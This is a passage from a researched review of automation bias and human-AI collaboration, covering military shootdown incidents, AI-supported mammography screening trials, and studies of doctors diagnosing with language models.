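The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) does not support the claim that the crew overrode a correct identification from Aegis. In it, Admiral William Crowe, then the top US military officer, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The crew had to make that judgment themselves, with no correct identification from Aegis to accept or reject.

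The ship's system had the correct altitude, and its recordings show the airliner climbing steadily. But an operator kept announcing that the airliner was descending towards the ship, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the display in front of him. He testified that he had worked with these people and had no reason to doubt them. Medical specialists who assisted the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are already sure of a threat reject information that doesn't fit.

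The equipment also made the mistake easier. One operator had picked up a signal associated with Iranian F-14s. It may have come from another aircraft on the ground, because his device kept pointing at the airfield until someone moved it by hand. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude. Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, while General George Crist, who ordered the investigation, wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

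During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile. The two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's engagements in the campaign, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened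 the skills operators needed to track everything else in the air.

That looks like automation bias, but the Board also blamed the electronic system meant to tell friend from foe, which "performed very poorly". It also blamed weak communications, which could leave a battery largely isolated. It cautioned that investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes.

In Hawley's account of the F-18 case, commanders had responded to the Tornado incident by putting the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before Patriot fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so Patriot fired. The officer may have believed the false track, but he had not decided to shoot. He misjudged what the system would do next, and knowing that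 its software sometimes misclassified aircraft would not have been enough to prevent that mistake.

The Vincennes crew did not use correct altitude data, while the Patriot crews did not stop a launch based on a wrong classification. A general instruction to trust the machine more, or less, would have helped in one case and done harm in the other. Crews in both cases needed a quick way to check the fact that mattered, and enough time to use it.

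### Remedies

The simplest proposal is to make people judge a case before they see the machine's advice. This should reduce omissions, because the person has to examine the case without knowing whether the machine will raise an alert. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs got users to think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently.

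Answering before seeing advice doesn't stop people from following wrong advice. Everyone in the aircraft experiment answered first, and the young members of the public still followed wrong AI advice about 18% of the time. Clinicians in the seven diagnostic studies also answered first, and in most of those studies their bigger problem was keeping their own wrong answers. Committing to an answer may make people less willing to change it, but these studies can't show whether it did because they had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

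Another remedy is to tell users how confident they should be in the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light that the researchers derived from three language models of different families. The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

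This is good evidence that a warning tied to the individual case can help, although the trial doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The traffic light was closer to a second opinion than to a statement of the model's own confidence. The conditions probably favoured it, because the researchers had planted the errors and there was no particular reason for three other models to make the same ones. Language models' natural mistakes may overlap more, in which case the light could turn green on a wrong answer.

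A general statement about reliability is riskier. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Cadets evidently respond to such labels, which helps them only when the labels are accurate.

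There is weaker evidence for explaining the machine's reasons to doctors to help them tell good advice from bad. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant benefit on average, and Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation is most likely to help when it makes the answer quicker to check. If software labels an aircraft hostile and highlights the wing tip, the operator can compare that wing tip with the guide. A fluent paragraph about why the aircraft is hostile would take her longer to read and might not contain anything she could check.

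The West Point result seems to support training as a remedy, but people were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. The doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had 20 hours of training and still did worse with flawed advice. The training may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits with practice on a chatbot, and notes that evaluation of such training remains limited.

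The content of training matters as well as the amount. The Patriot crews had been trained to trust the system. After 2003 the Army added exercises based on incidents like the shootdowns and taught operators to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that the courses had not become much longer. The curve found by Horowitz and Kahn suggests that people with a little knowledge are the most prone to automation bias. If so, a short introductory course could turn sceptical beginners into overconfident users. Their survey compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a course, so it does not show that this happens, but the risk is a reason to test short courses before relying on them.

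### Is reliance the right thing to measure?

All these remedies aim to make people accept good advice and reject bad advice. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that this is often the wrong goal in clinics. They object to judging clinical AI mainly by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task, which they abbreviate as TRAP.

Their first complaint is that doctors rarely face a choice between simply accepting and rejecting advice. A doctor in intensive care might follow part of a treatment recommendation and leave the rest because the patient's condition is urgent. Experiments also tend to show the advice at a fixed point, after the clinician has reviewed the case, whereas a hospital's software might deliver it as a bedside alert, or after the doctor has entered an order, when it is useless. A system can also be useful in ways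 that accuracy scores don't measure, for example if a doctor uses its explanation to talk a patient through a decision.

Sivaraman and colleagues argue that wrong advice from an AI can still help a patient. In an experiment, a doctor who takes a wrong AI diagnosis seriously has made an error, but in a clinic the same advice might lead her to order a test or an early follow-up appointment, which could benefit the patient. The researchers therefore want studies to measure what clinicians do after receiving advice and whether it serves the clinicians' goals. They would still keep some measures of reliance, and they accept that calibrated trust is essential when an opaque, error-prone system performs a critical task.

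The argument is strongest for open-ended work, such as managing a patient over several days, and weaker for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to recall a woman after a mammogram. Even in open-ended work, wrong advice may lead to something useful, but an extra test can also have downsides, including false alarms. This is a reason to measure outcomes rather than assume they are good. The trial by Qazi and colleagues partly did this by scoring the doctors' proposed next steps, but it used written cases, so the doctors could not get new test results that might have corrected the diagnosis.

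## Sharing the reading of medical images

Screening programmes can decide beforehand which scans go to people, which to software and which to both. This can limit how often radiologists follow bad machine advice or reject good advice, because they can make these errors only on scans where they receive advice. Breast screening has the most evidence on how to divide the scans. European guidelines recommend two readings of every mammogram, although fewer than one woman in a hundred turns out to have cancer, so software could take over a lot of the reading.

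### Four ways to divide a pile of scans

Software can replace one of the two readers, so that a radiologist and the software each read every scan. It can sort scans by whether one radiologist or two will read them. It can clear normal scans by itself, so that some women get a result without any person seeing their images. Or it can decide the cases where it is reliable, whether normal or abnormal, and defer the rest to people.

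The table compares the work these arrangements leave for radiologists. The percentages come from studies described below, and the totals leave out consensus meetings.

| Arrangement | What radiologists read | Readings per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading | Every scan twice | 2,000 |
| AI as second reader | Every scan once | 1,000 |
| AI as sorter | Every scan once, and the riskiest 7% a second time | 1,070 |
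| AI clears normal scans | The other 43% twice | 860 |
| Deferral | 62% twice | 1,240 |

When software takes over the easy scans, the drop in the number of readings overstates the time saved, because easy scans are quicker to read. In the German programme, radiologists using the software spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan it had tagged normal and 67 seconds on any other. Scans tagged normal made up 59% of their scans but only about 46% of their reading time.

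### When to pass a case on

An expected loss is the chance of an error multiplied by its cost. Under the basic deferral rule, the machine passes a case to a clinician when

machine's expected loss > clinician's expected loss + cost of the clinician's time

Suppose that a missed disease counts as a loss of 100, a clinician's reading counts as a loss of 2, and the clinician errs on 5% of cases of a certain kind. Passing such a case to the clinician has an expected loss of 100 × 0.05 + 2, or 7. If the machine has an 8% chance of error, its expected loss is 8, so the case goes to the clinician. If it has a 6% chance of error, its expected loss is 6, so it keeps the case. The clinician would be slightly more accurate, but her accuracy would reduce the expected loss by only 1, which is less than the 2 her time would add.

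The clinician's error rate matters as much as the machine's. If she errs on 10% of blurred scans, the expected loss from passing one to her is 12, so a machine with an 11% chance of error should keep it. A rule that gives people every scan that is hard for the machine would pass this one on and increase the expected loss.

Computer scientists have worked on learning such a rule from data since at least 2018, when David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel published a method they called learning to defer. They trained the machine using a record of the human's past decisions, so that it could learn to keep the cases that person often got wrong. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag treated "pass it on" as one more answer the machine could give, alongside the possible diagnoses, and showed how to train it to approach the best division of cases, given enough data. Amin, Yin and Khanna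 point out in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) that this research usually assumes the machine may make the final decision, which many hospitals do not allow.

CoDoC, which Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2023, was easier to add to an existing product because it left the diagnostic software unchanged. For each past case it needed only the software's score, the clinician's decision and the true result. From these it learned the ranges of scores in which clinicians had done better than the software, and it sent new cases in those ranges to a clinician. On stored British mammograms it produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading without missing more cancers. The test reused decisions that doctors had made when they read every case, so it could not measure how they would judge if they saw only the cases CoDoC sent them.

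A later Dutch study used only the machine's uncertainty to decide which scans radiologists would read. According to Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy*, the software's decision on whether to recall a woman stood when its uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read the other scans. With the best measure of uncertainty, this approach would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000, almost the same as having two radiologists read every scan.

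Averages like these can hide newly missed cancers. The radiology news site AuntMinnie describes a 52-year-old woman from the study who had an early cancer. One radiologist rated her scan normal, the other rated it suspicious, and an arbitrator recalled her. The software rated her scan normal with high confidence, so under the new rule no radiologist would have read it.

### The Swedish trial

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how the MASAI trial tested the sorter on 105,934 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. After each woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned her scan to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those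 scored 10.

The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the images unmarked, then looked again with the software's marks on suspicious areas. Their instructions were to recall women in the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but a person made every recall decision. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to choose which group's scans to read.

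The results on cancer detection and workload come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Those on interval cancers, which are found between screenings, come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
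|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings. False positives were about equally common in both groups.

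The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, because an efficient reading of a scan may still miss a tumour. The researchers set out to show that the AI group would have at most 20% more of these cancers than the control group. It had 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial narrowly met its goal, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but the researchers reported these counts only descriptively.

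Sensitivity rose significantly, but the figure needs careful interpretation. The published rates correspond to 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the gap may be chance. The rest must be cancers that would have stayed undetected beyond the follow-up period. Finding those early helps a woman if the tumour would have become dangerous, but if it would never have harmed her, she has been treated unnecessarily. Doctors call this overdiagnosis, and it increases the measured sensitivity.

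*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, interprets the early results as a sign of real benefit, since most of the extra tumours were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Earlier detection would produce this pattern, but overdiagnosed tumours also tend to be small and contained. The in situ cancers, whose cells have not yet spread into surrounding tissue, are better evidence for the panel's view. Radiologists found 68 of these with AI and 45 without it. About half of the increase was in high-grade disease, and none was in the lowest grade. Later screening rounds should help to settle the matter, because fewer dangerous tumours should turn up in them if AI is finding such tumours early.

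MASAI also changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from sorting. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence their radiologists, and expected them to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and search harder on high-risk ones. The marks may have helped too. All the reading took place at one centre, with one make of X-ray machine and one AI product, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. Dropping the second reading might be less safe in a programme with less experienced staff.

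### How much reading is worth doing

An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women in MASAI gives the number of cancers found at each risk level in the AI group, which makes it possible to apply the deferral rule.

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

With the costs in the example above, 100 for a missed disease and 2 for a reading, only the last group would be worth a radiologist's time. Finding one cancer among the scans scored 8 or 9 takes 212 readings, at a cost of 424. Few screening programmes would accept leaving all the other groups unread, so most must consider a missed cancer far more than 50 times as costly as a reading.

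Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300 second readings. Screening programmes that pay for second readings apparently think finding one more cancer is worth at least that many. By this rough standard, scans with scores of 8 and 9 are clearly worth having a person read. The lowest-risk scans, at about 5,100 readings per cancer, are much harder to judge because 2,300 is only a minimum. The calculation also leaves out the harm of false alarms, which makes reading low-risk scans look more worthwhile than it is.

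### Cancers in scans tagged normal

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, gives more detail on the scans that software might clear. It was much larger than MASAI, with 119 radiologists at 12 sites, but it was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each scan. A scan counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers had used the software, and for 152,970 of the 260,739 women in that group, only one reader had.

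This freedom caused a serious problem. Before opening a scan, radiologists could see in the software's list whether it had been tagged normal. Some read the tagged scans in the new software and then switched to their old viewer for the others, partly because the new software at first could not zoom all four images together. The AI group therefore received more than its share of easy scans.

The researchers corrected for this by giving the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to have ended up in either group, given who read them and whether the software had tagged them normal. Before the correction, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, a gain of about 8%. The correction raised the gain to 17.6% and changed recalls from clearly higher in the AI group to slightly lower. Several alternative methods gave similar results, and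 a test with an imaginary treatment found almost no effect, as it should have. The adjusted result is credible, but it depends on a statistical model in a way that MASAI's does not.

In the AI group, alerts that appeared when a radiologist cleared a highly suspicious scan led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second reader might have caught some. Radiologists rejected about half the alerts they saw, and only follow-up will show how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer.

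The software also tagged 154,891 scans in this group as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers. If radiologists had not read these scans, almost 1,900 healthy women would have avoided a recall, and 20 women with cancer would have been told their scans were normal. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how much weight to give a missed cancer, which is for the screening programme and the women it invites to decide.

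Careful readers might also find more than twenty cancers. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software rated normal, or one in about 4,300, compared with one in about 7,700 in the AI group. The "normal" tag may have made radiologists in the AI group less careful. However, they recalled a slightly larger share of these scans than the control group did, which counts against that explanation. With so few cancers, the difference in detection rates could also be due to chance.

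### Software in place of a reader

In ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm study, two radiologists and an AI system read every scan, so the researchers could compare combinations of readers on the same women. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. AuntMinnie reported in 2023 that the AI alone performed on a par with two radiologists, and quoted the senior author as saying that AI can now "assist and replace" radiologist readings. Because two radiologists read every scan, none of them worked with AI as the only other reader.

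Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study, published in Nature Medicine in March 2026, in which software excluded about two-thirds of the examinations from human reading. Cancer detection rose by 15% and recalls rose by nearly as much, so the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated that recalls would fall by 15% if nobody read the scans tagged normal. They assumed that radiologists would judge the remaining scans just as they had before. In the 2026 study, radiologists saw only the remaining scans, and recalls rose. The two studies differ in other ways, including the software and the share of scans it removed, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But it suggests that a programme should not plan its clinics around a calculation based on past readings.

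MASAI supports a more limited change than either study. In a news release quoted by HealthDay, Gommers said the trial does not support replacing health professionals with AI, because at least one radiologist still has to read each scan. More randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK, according to ScienceBlog.

### Why predictions alone helped so little

In the screening studies, software changed both who read a scan and what they saw. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with chest X-rays that isolated the effect of giving radiologists a prediction. Each of the 227 professional radiologists worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's probability for each possible disease, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and the X-ray with both. The history included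 the treating doctor's reason for ordering the scan, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had.

An X-ray is often not enough to settle a diagnosis, and patients' records seldom contain a definitive test. The researchers therefore scored each answer against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. By that standard the AI, a model from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Participants' diagnoses did not improve on average when they were given the AI's predictions, but did when they were given the clinical history.

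The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they weren't ignoring it. They did better with the AI than without it when its predictions were highly confident, and worse when they were uncertain. The AI also improved the readings of radiologists who were unsure of their own judgement and worsened those of radiologists who were confident.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists give the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own information, which is called automation neglect. They also double-count shared evidence, as described earlier, because the prediction comes partly from the same X-ray they have just read. In their model, automation neglect alone still leaves a radiologist better off with the AI than without it, but double counting can leave her worse off.

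An invented case shows how. In the model, a radiologist diagnoses a disease when

probability of disease / probability of no disease > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

If missing a disease is 50 times as bad as raising a false alarm, a radiologist should act whenever the probability of disease is above about 2%. Suppose she has examined a faint shadow, read the patient's history and correctly concluded that the probability is 1%. The AI, which has analysed the same shadow but not the history, estimates 20%. If she treats that estimate as new evidence and revises her own to 3%, even this small change takes her over the threshold, and she raises a false alarm.

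The researchers then looked for the best way to assign each case, using only the AI's prediction and the cost of the radiologist's time. A case could go to a radiologist, to the AI, or, as a third option added to standard deferral, to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They found that most cases should go to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to both. Many more cases should go to both if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, so the finding applies to current users and could change with better training.

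It also may not apply directly to mammography. Women who come for routine screening usually have no symptoms, so the radiologist has less information of her own to weigh against the software's. A mark on an image also points the radiologist to something she can check, unlike a bare probability.

### The case for separate roles

Results like these led Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the chest X-ray experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol to argue for role separation in a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. Under role separation, radiologists and AI stop working together on the same judgment. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar described radiologists as "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it".

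The editorial proposes three arrangements. In the first, AI goes first and prepares the case, for example by gathering the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images. In the second, the radiologist interprets the images first, and AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up. In the third, AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and the two work together on the rest. RSNA gives the example of a trauma centre that lets AI go first on chest X-rays overnight but has doctors go first when they are teaching trainees.

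Carey's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* reports that Rajpurkar and Topol favour dividing cases between AI and doctors, either by clearing normal scans or by sorting scans by risk. They concede that AI must get much better at handling clinical context before it can be widely used to prepare cases, and they want hospitals to run pilots and publish the results.

The chest X-ray experiment supports them directly, but the two are not independent, because Rajpurkar helped write both. MASAI supports them less than it first appears to. It divided scans by risk, but a radiologist read every scan with the AI's score on the screen. The researchers chose this design to make use of the score's influence on the radiologist. The best trial of case allocation was therefore also a successful trial of close assistance.

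### What happens to the people and the cleared scans

Dividing the cases changes what radiologists see. In MASAI, one in 14 scans with the top score came from a woman with cancer, compared with about one in 160 across the whole AI group. A radiologist who reads only high-risk scans will expect cancer more often, and may recall more women. That could be useful if her old threshold for recall was too high. Reading only high-risk scans could also tire her, since she no longer has easy scans between the hard ones.

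Either way, the deferral rule then uses an outdated error rate. In the worked example, the clinician erred on 5% of cases when she was reading everything. If reading mostly hard cases raises this to 7%, the expected loss from passing a case on is 9, and the machine should keep the case with an 8% chance of error. If reading fewer scans lowers her error rate to 3%, the expected loss is 5, and she should read even the case with a 6% chance of error. A hospital has to measure her error rate again after dividing the work, then adjust the division. It should also check whether she is losing skill at the work the software has taken over, a risk that studies of endoscopists have raised.

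Mistakes in cleared scans are harder to measure, because no one has looked at those scans. A hospital could have radiologists read a random sample, but cancers are so rare in cleared scans that, at the rate in the German AI group, they would need to read about 77,000 to find ten cancers. Linking screening records to a cancer registry is more practical, but the results arrive a year or two later, and by then the manufacturer may have replaced the software. The German programme's supplier updated its AI models three times during the study.

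Updates do not necessarily fix these misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of Transpara on stored scans. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the share stayed at about 45%. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the scans for more than half of these interval cancers. Some of the tumours were probably invisible at the time, so a second reader might not have found them either.

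Software that reads only images will also miss what women tell the staff. In the early MASAI analysis, radiologists recalled 440 women whose scans scored 1 to 9, 114 of them because they had reported symptoms such as a lump. A programme that lets software clear scans on its own therefore needs a separate route to a doctor for any woman with symptoms, even if her mammogram looks normal.

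## Diagnosis with language models

A language model, which writes text in reply to text, leaves much more to its user than screening software, which answers one fixed question about every scan. The doctor decides what to tell the model about the patient, what to ask and when to stop. The reply may contain several diagnoses, reasons for each and a list of tests, and the doctor can use one part and ignore the rest. Two doctors who consult the same model about the same patient can therefore get different advice.

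An early trial, from the end of 2023, showed how much can be lost this way. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4, a 2023 model, through ChatGPT Plus as well as their usual reference sources. The other half had only the usual sources. The cases described real patients and had never been published, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the responses without knowing who had used the model.

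The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was two percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

All 22 doctors whose transcripts survived had used the model, so they had not simply ignored it. The model's score of 92% is uncertain because it comes from three runs through six cases, and the interval for its lead over the unaided doctors ran from 2 to 30 points. The model also started from a summary of the history, examination and test results that a doctor had already collected. Even so, doctors with access to the model scored far below the model alone.

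### Where the conversation breaks down

Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompts explains much of the gap. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts and gave the model each whole case together with the questions. The doctors got no training and could ask whatever they liked. Experience with chatbots might therefore have helped. Doctors who used one more than once a month scored five points higher with GPT-4 than without it, while the others scored no higher, but the groups were too small for this to be strong evidence.

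*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, mentions two further explanations: that doctors stuck to their first diagnosis, and that they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. It points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) asked 12 clinicians to think aloud as they worked through complex written cases with language models. The clinicians often gave the model plenty of detail about the patient, but then used it like a reference book, skimming the reply for one point that confirmed what they already thought. They rarely asked the model to argue for another diagnosis or to find a weakness in their own.

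Joint reasoning thus failed both when clinicians questioned the model and when they read its answers, so better prompts alone would not have fixed it. Clinicians engaged more deeply when the researchers presented the model as a specialist who needed a formal referral note, and when a diagram of its reasoning let them compare the options at a glance. With only twelve participants thinking aloud, the study can't establish how common these patterns are, and it did not measure whether deeper engagement produced better diagnoses.

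Consulting a model seems to help doctors more with some questions than with others. In a companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about how to treat the patients in five written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. They also took longer over each case, and GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it, according to Rahdari and colleagues. One possible reason is that a treatment plan has many parts, so a doctor can add a forgotten test or precaution from the model's list without giving up anything she believes, whereas accepting a different diagnosis means deciding that her own was wrong.

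### Who gives the first opinion

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers tried to improve the conversation between doctor and model by instructing GPT-4 to act as a diagnostic partner. The model analysed the case, set out where its answer agreed and disagreed with the clinician's, criticised each diagnosis and invited discussion. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 American doctors used it on the six cases from the earlier trial and were scored in the same way.

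The researchers randomly assigned sessions to one of two orders. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted in the case and saw the model's analysis before giving any answers. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors answered using their usual sources, pasted in the case and their answers, read the model's response, and then kept or revised their answers.

| | Trial by Goh and colleagues (median score) | Trial by Everett and colleagues (mean score) |
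|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 74% | 75% |
| Doctors with AI | 76% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) |
| AI alone | 92% | 87% |

Both orders produced augmentation but not complementarity. The AI's own lead is uncertain because the researchers graded only 30 of its responses. They may also have lowered its score by counting only the first three of the seven next steps it proposed, since they had not told it to rank them.

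No group worked without AI throughout, so the 75% for doctors without AI comes from the AI-second group's first answers. Part of that group's seven-point gain may therefore come from looking at the case a second time. The AI-first result avoids this problem because it compares two different groups, but doctors who expected a chance to revise may have put less effort into their first answers.

Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement on the earlier trial, because the model alone scored about the same in both. But in the second trial, a facilitator also showed the doctors how to paste in the whole case, and far fewer of them were new to chatbots. Giving the model all the facts might have produced most of the gain, even without synthesis or critique. A group that pasted the whole case into ordinary ChatGPT would have shown whether it did.

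Whether the AI went first made little difference to the total score. The AI-first group scored three points higher, with an interval from about −2 to 8, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This favours letting the AI go first, but it is one of several secondary results and needs to be replicated.

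It also conflicts with the usual advice that doctors should commit to an answer before they see the machine's. One reason may be that the model did not give the AI-second group an independent opinion. Its instructions were to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but the case and the answers arrived in the same message. In a sample of 29 cases from this group, the list that the model was meant to produce independently contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the model had not been given a doctor's answers, its list contained all three diagnoses given by a doctor for the same case only 3% of the time.

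This is double counting again, except that the doctor creates the overlap herself by telling the model what she suspects. Doctors who consult a model mainly for confirmation, as those in the study by Rahdari and colleagues did, are especially likely to be misled. A simple remedy is for software to send the model the case without the doctor's answers, save its reply, and only then compare the two.

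Discussion corrected some mistakes. One doctor noticed that the model had added a fever that was not in the case description, and the model withdrew the claim. But 14 of the 43 doctors in the AI-second group never wrote anything beyond the required input, and all 14 still changed some of their answers. Across that group, the model's response improved the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. Those 12 came from the system's normal operation, because this trial, unlike those described earlier, did not plant errors in the advice.

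### Combining answers without a conversation

A formula can keep the two opinions independent. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 sets of doctors' diagnoses from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosing cases. They asked five models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B) for the five most likely diagnoses in each case.

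The researchers first matched different names for the same disease, using a standard medical vocabulary. They then gave each diagnosis a score:

score = sum over all sources of (weight of the source / rank the source gave the diagnosis)

The weights came from accuracy on a separate set of cases. Each model had its own weight, and all the doctors shared one. For example, a doctor with a weight of 1 might suggest only pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, while a model with a weight of 1.2 puts a heart attack first and pericarditis second. The heart attack scores 1.2 and pericarditis scores 1 + 1.2/2, or 1.6, so the combined answer is pericarditis, even though the model has the higher weight.

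Adding one doctor's diagnoses improved the accuracy of every model, although four of the five models were better than the average doctor. This complementarity arose because doctors and models made different mistakes. The best model did not list the correct diagnosis in 34% of cases, and an individual doctor listed it in about 30% of those, or a tenth of all cases. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they seldom named the same disease. Thousands of wrong diagnoses are possible and usually only one or two are right, so agreement between independent sources is strong evidence that a diagnosis is correct. The models agreed with one another more often than with doctors, particularly when they were wrong, so a second model is a poorer check on the first than a doctor is.

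The result shows that doctors had something to add and that a rule based on past accuracy could make use of it. No doctor saw the combined list, so the study did not test whether doctors would use it well. The platform's editors may also have chosen cases for their teaching value and left out many of the easy ones that are common in clinics. Zöller and colleagues therefore treat the gains as an upper limit on what to expect in practice. The best model gained least from a doctor's input, which suggests that the benefit will shrink as models improve, unless doctors contribute information that the written case leaves out.

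### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

Trials with real patients supply such information and also show whether better diagnosis improves health. The largest trial of this kind took place in 16 primary care clinics that Penda Health runs around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma who often has no senior colleague to ask.

Officers using the clinics' software, AI Consult, do not have to decide what to ask it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes how it runs in the background of the electronic record while the officer types, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert means the model has flagged something in the notes as wrong or harmful. The model in the trial was GPT-4o, released in 2024, according to Michigan Public (2026). An earlier evaluation by the same programme had found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer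 treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool, but this result depended on an active effort to get them to use it.

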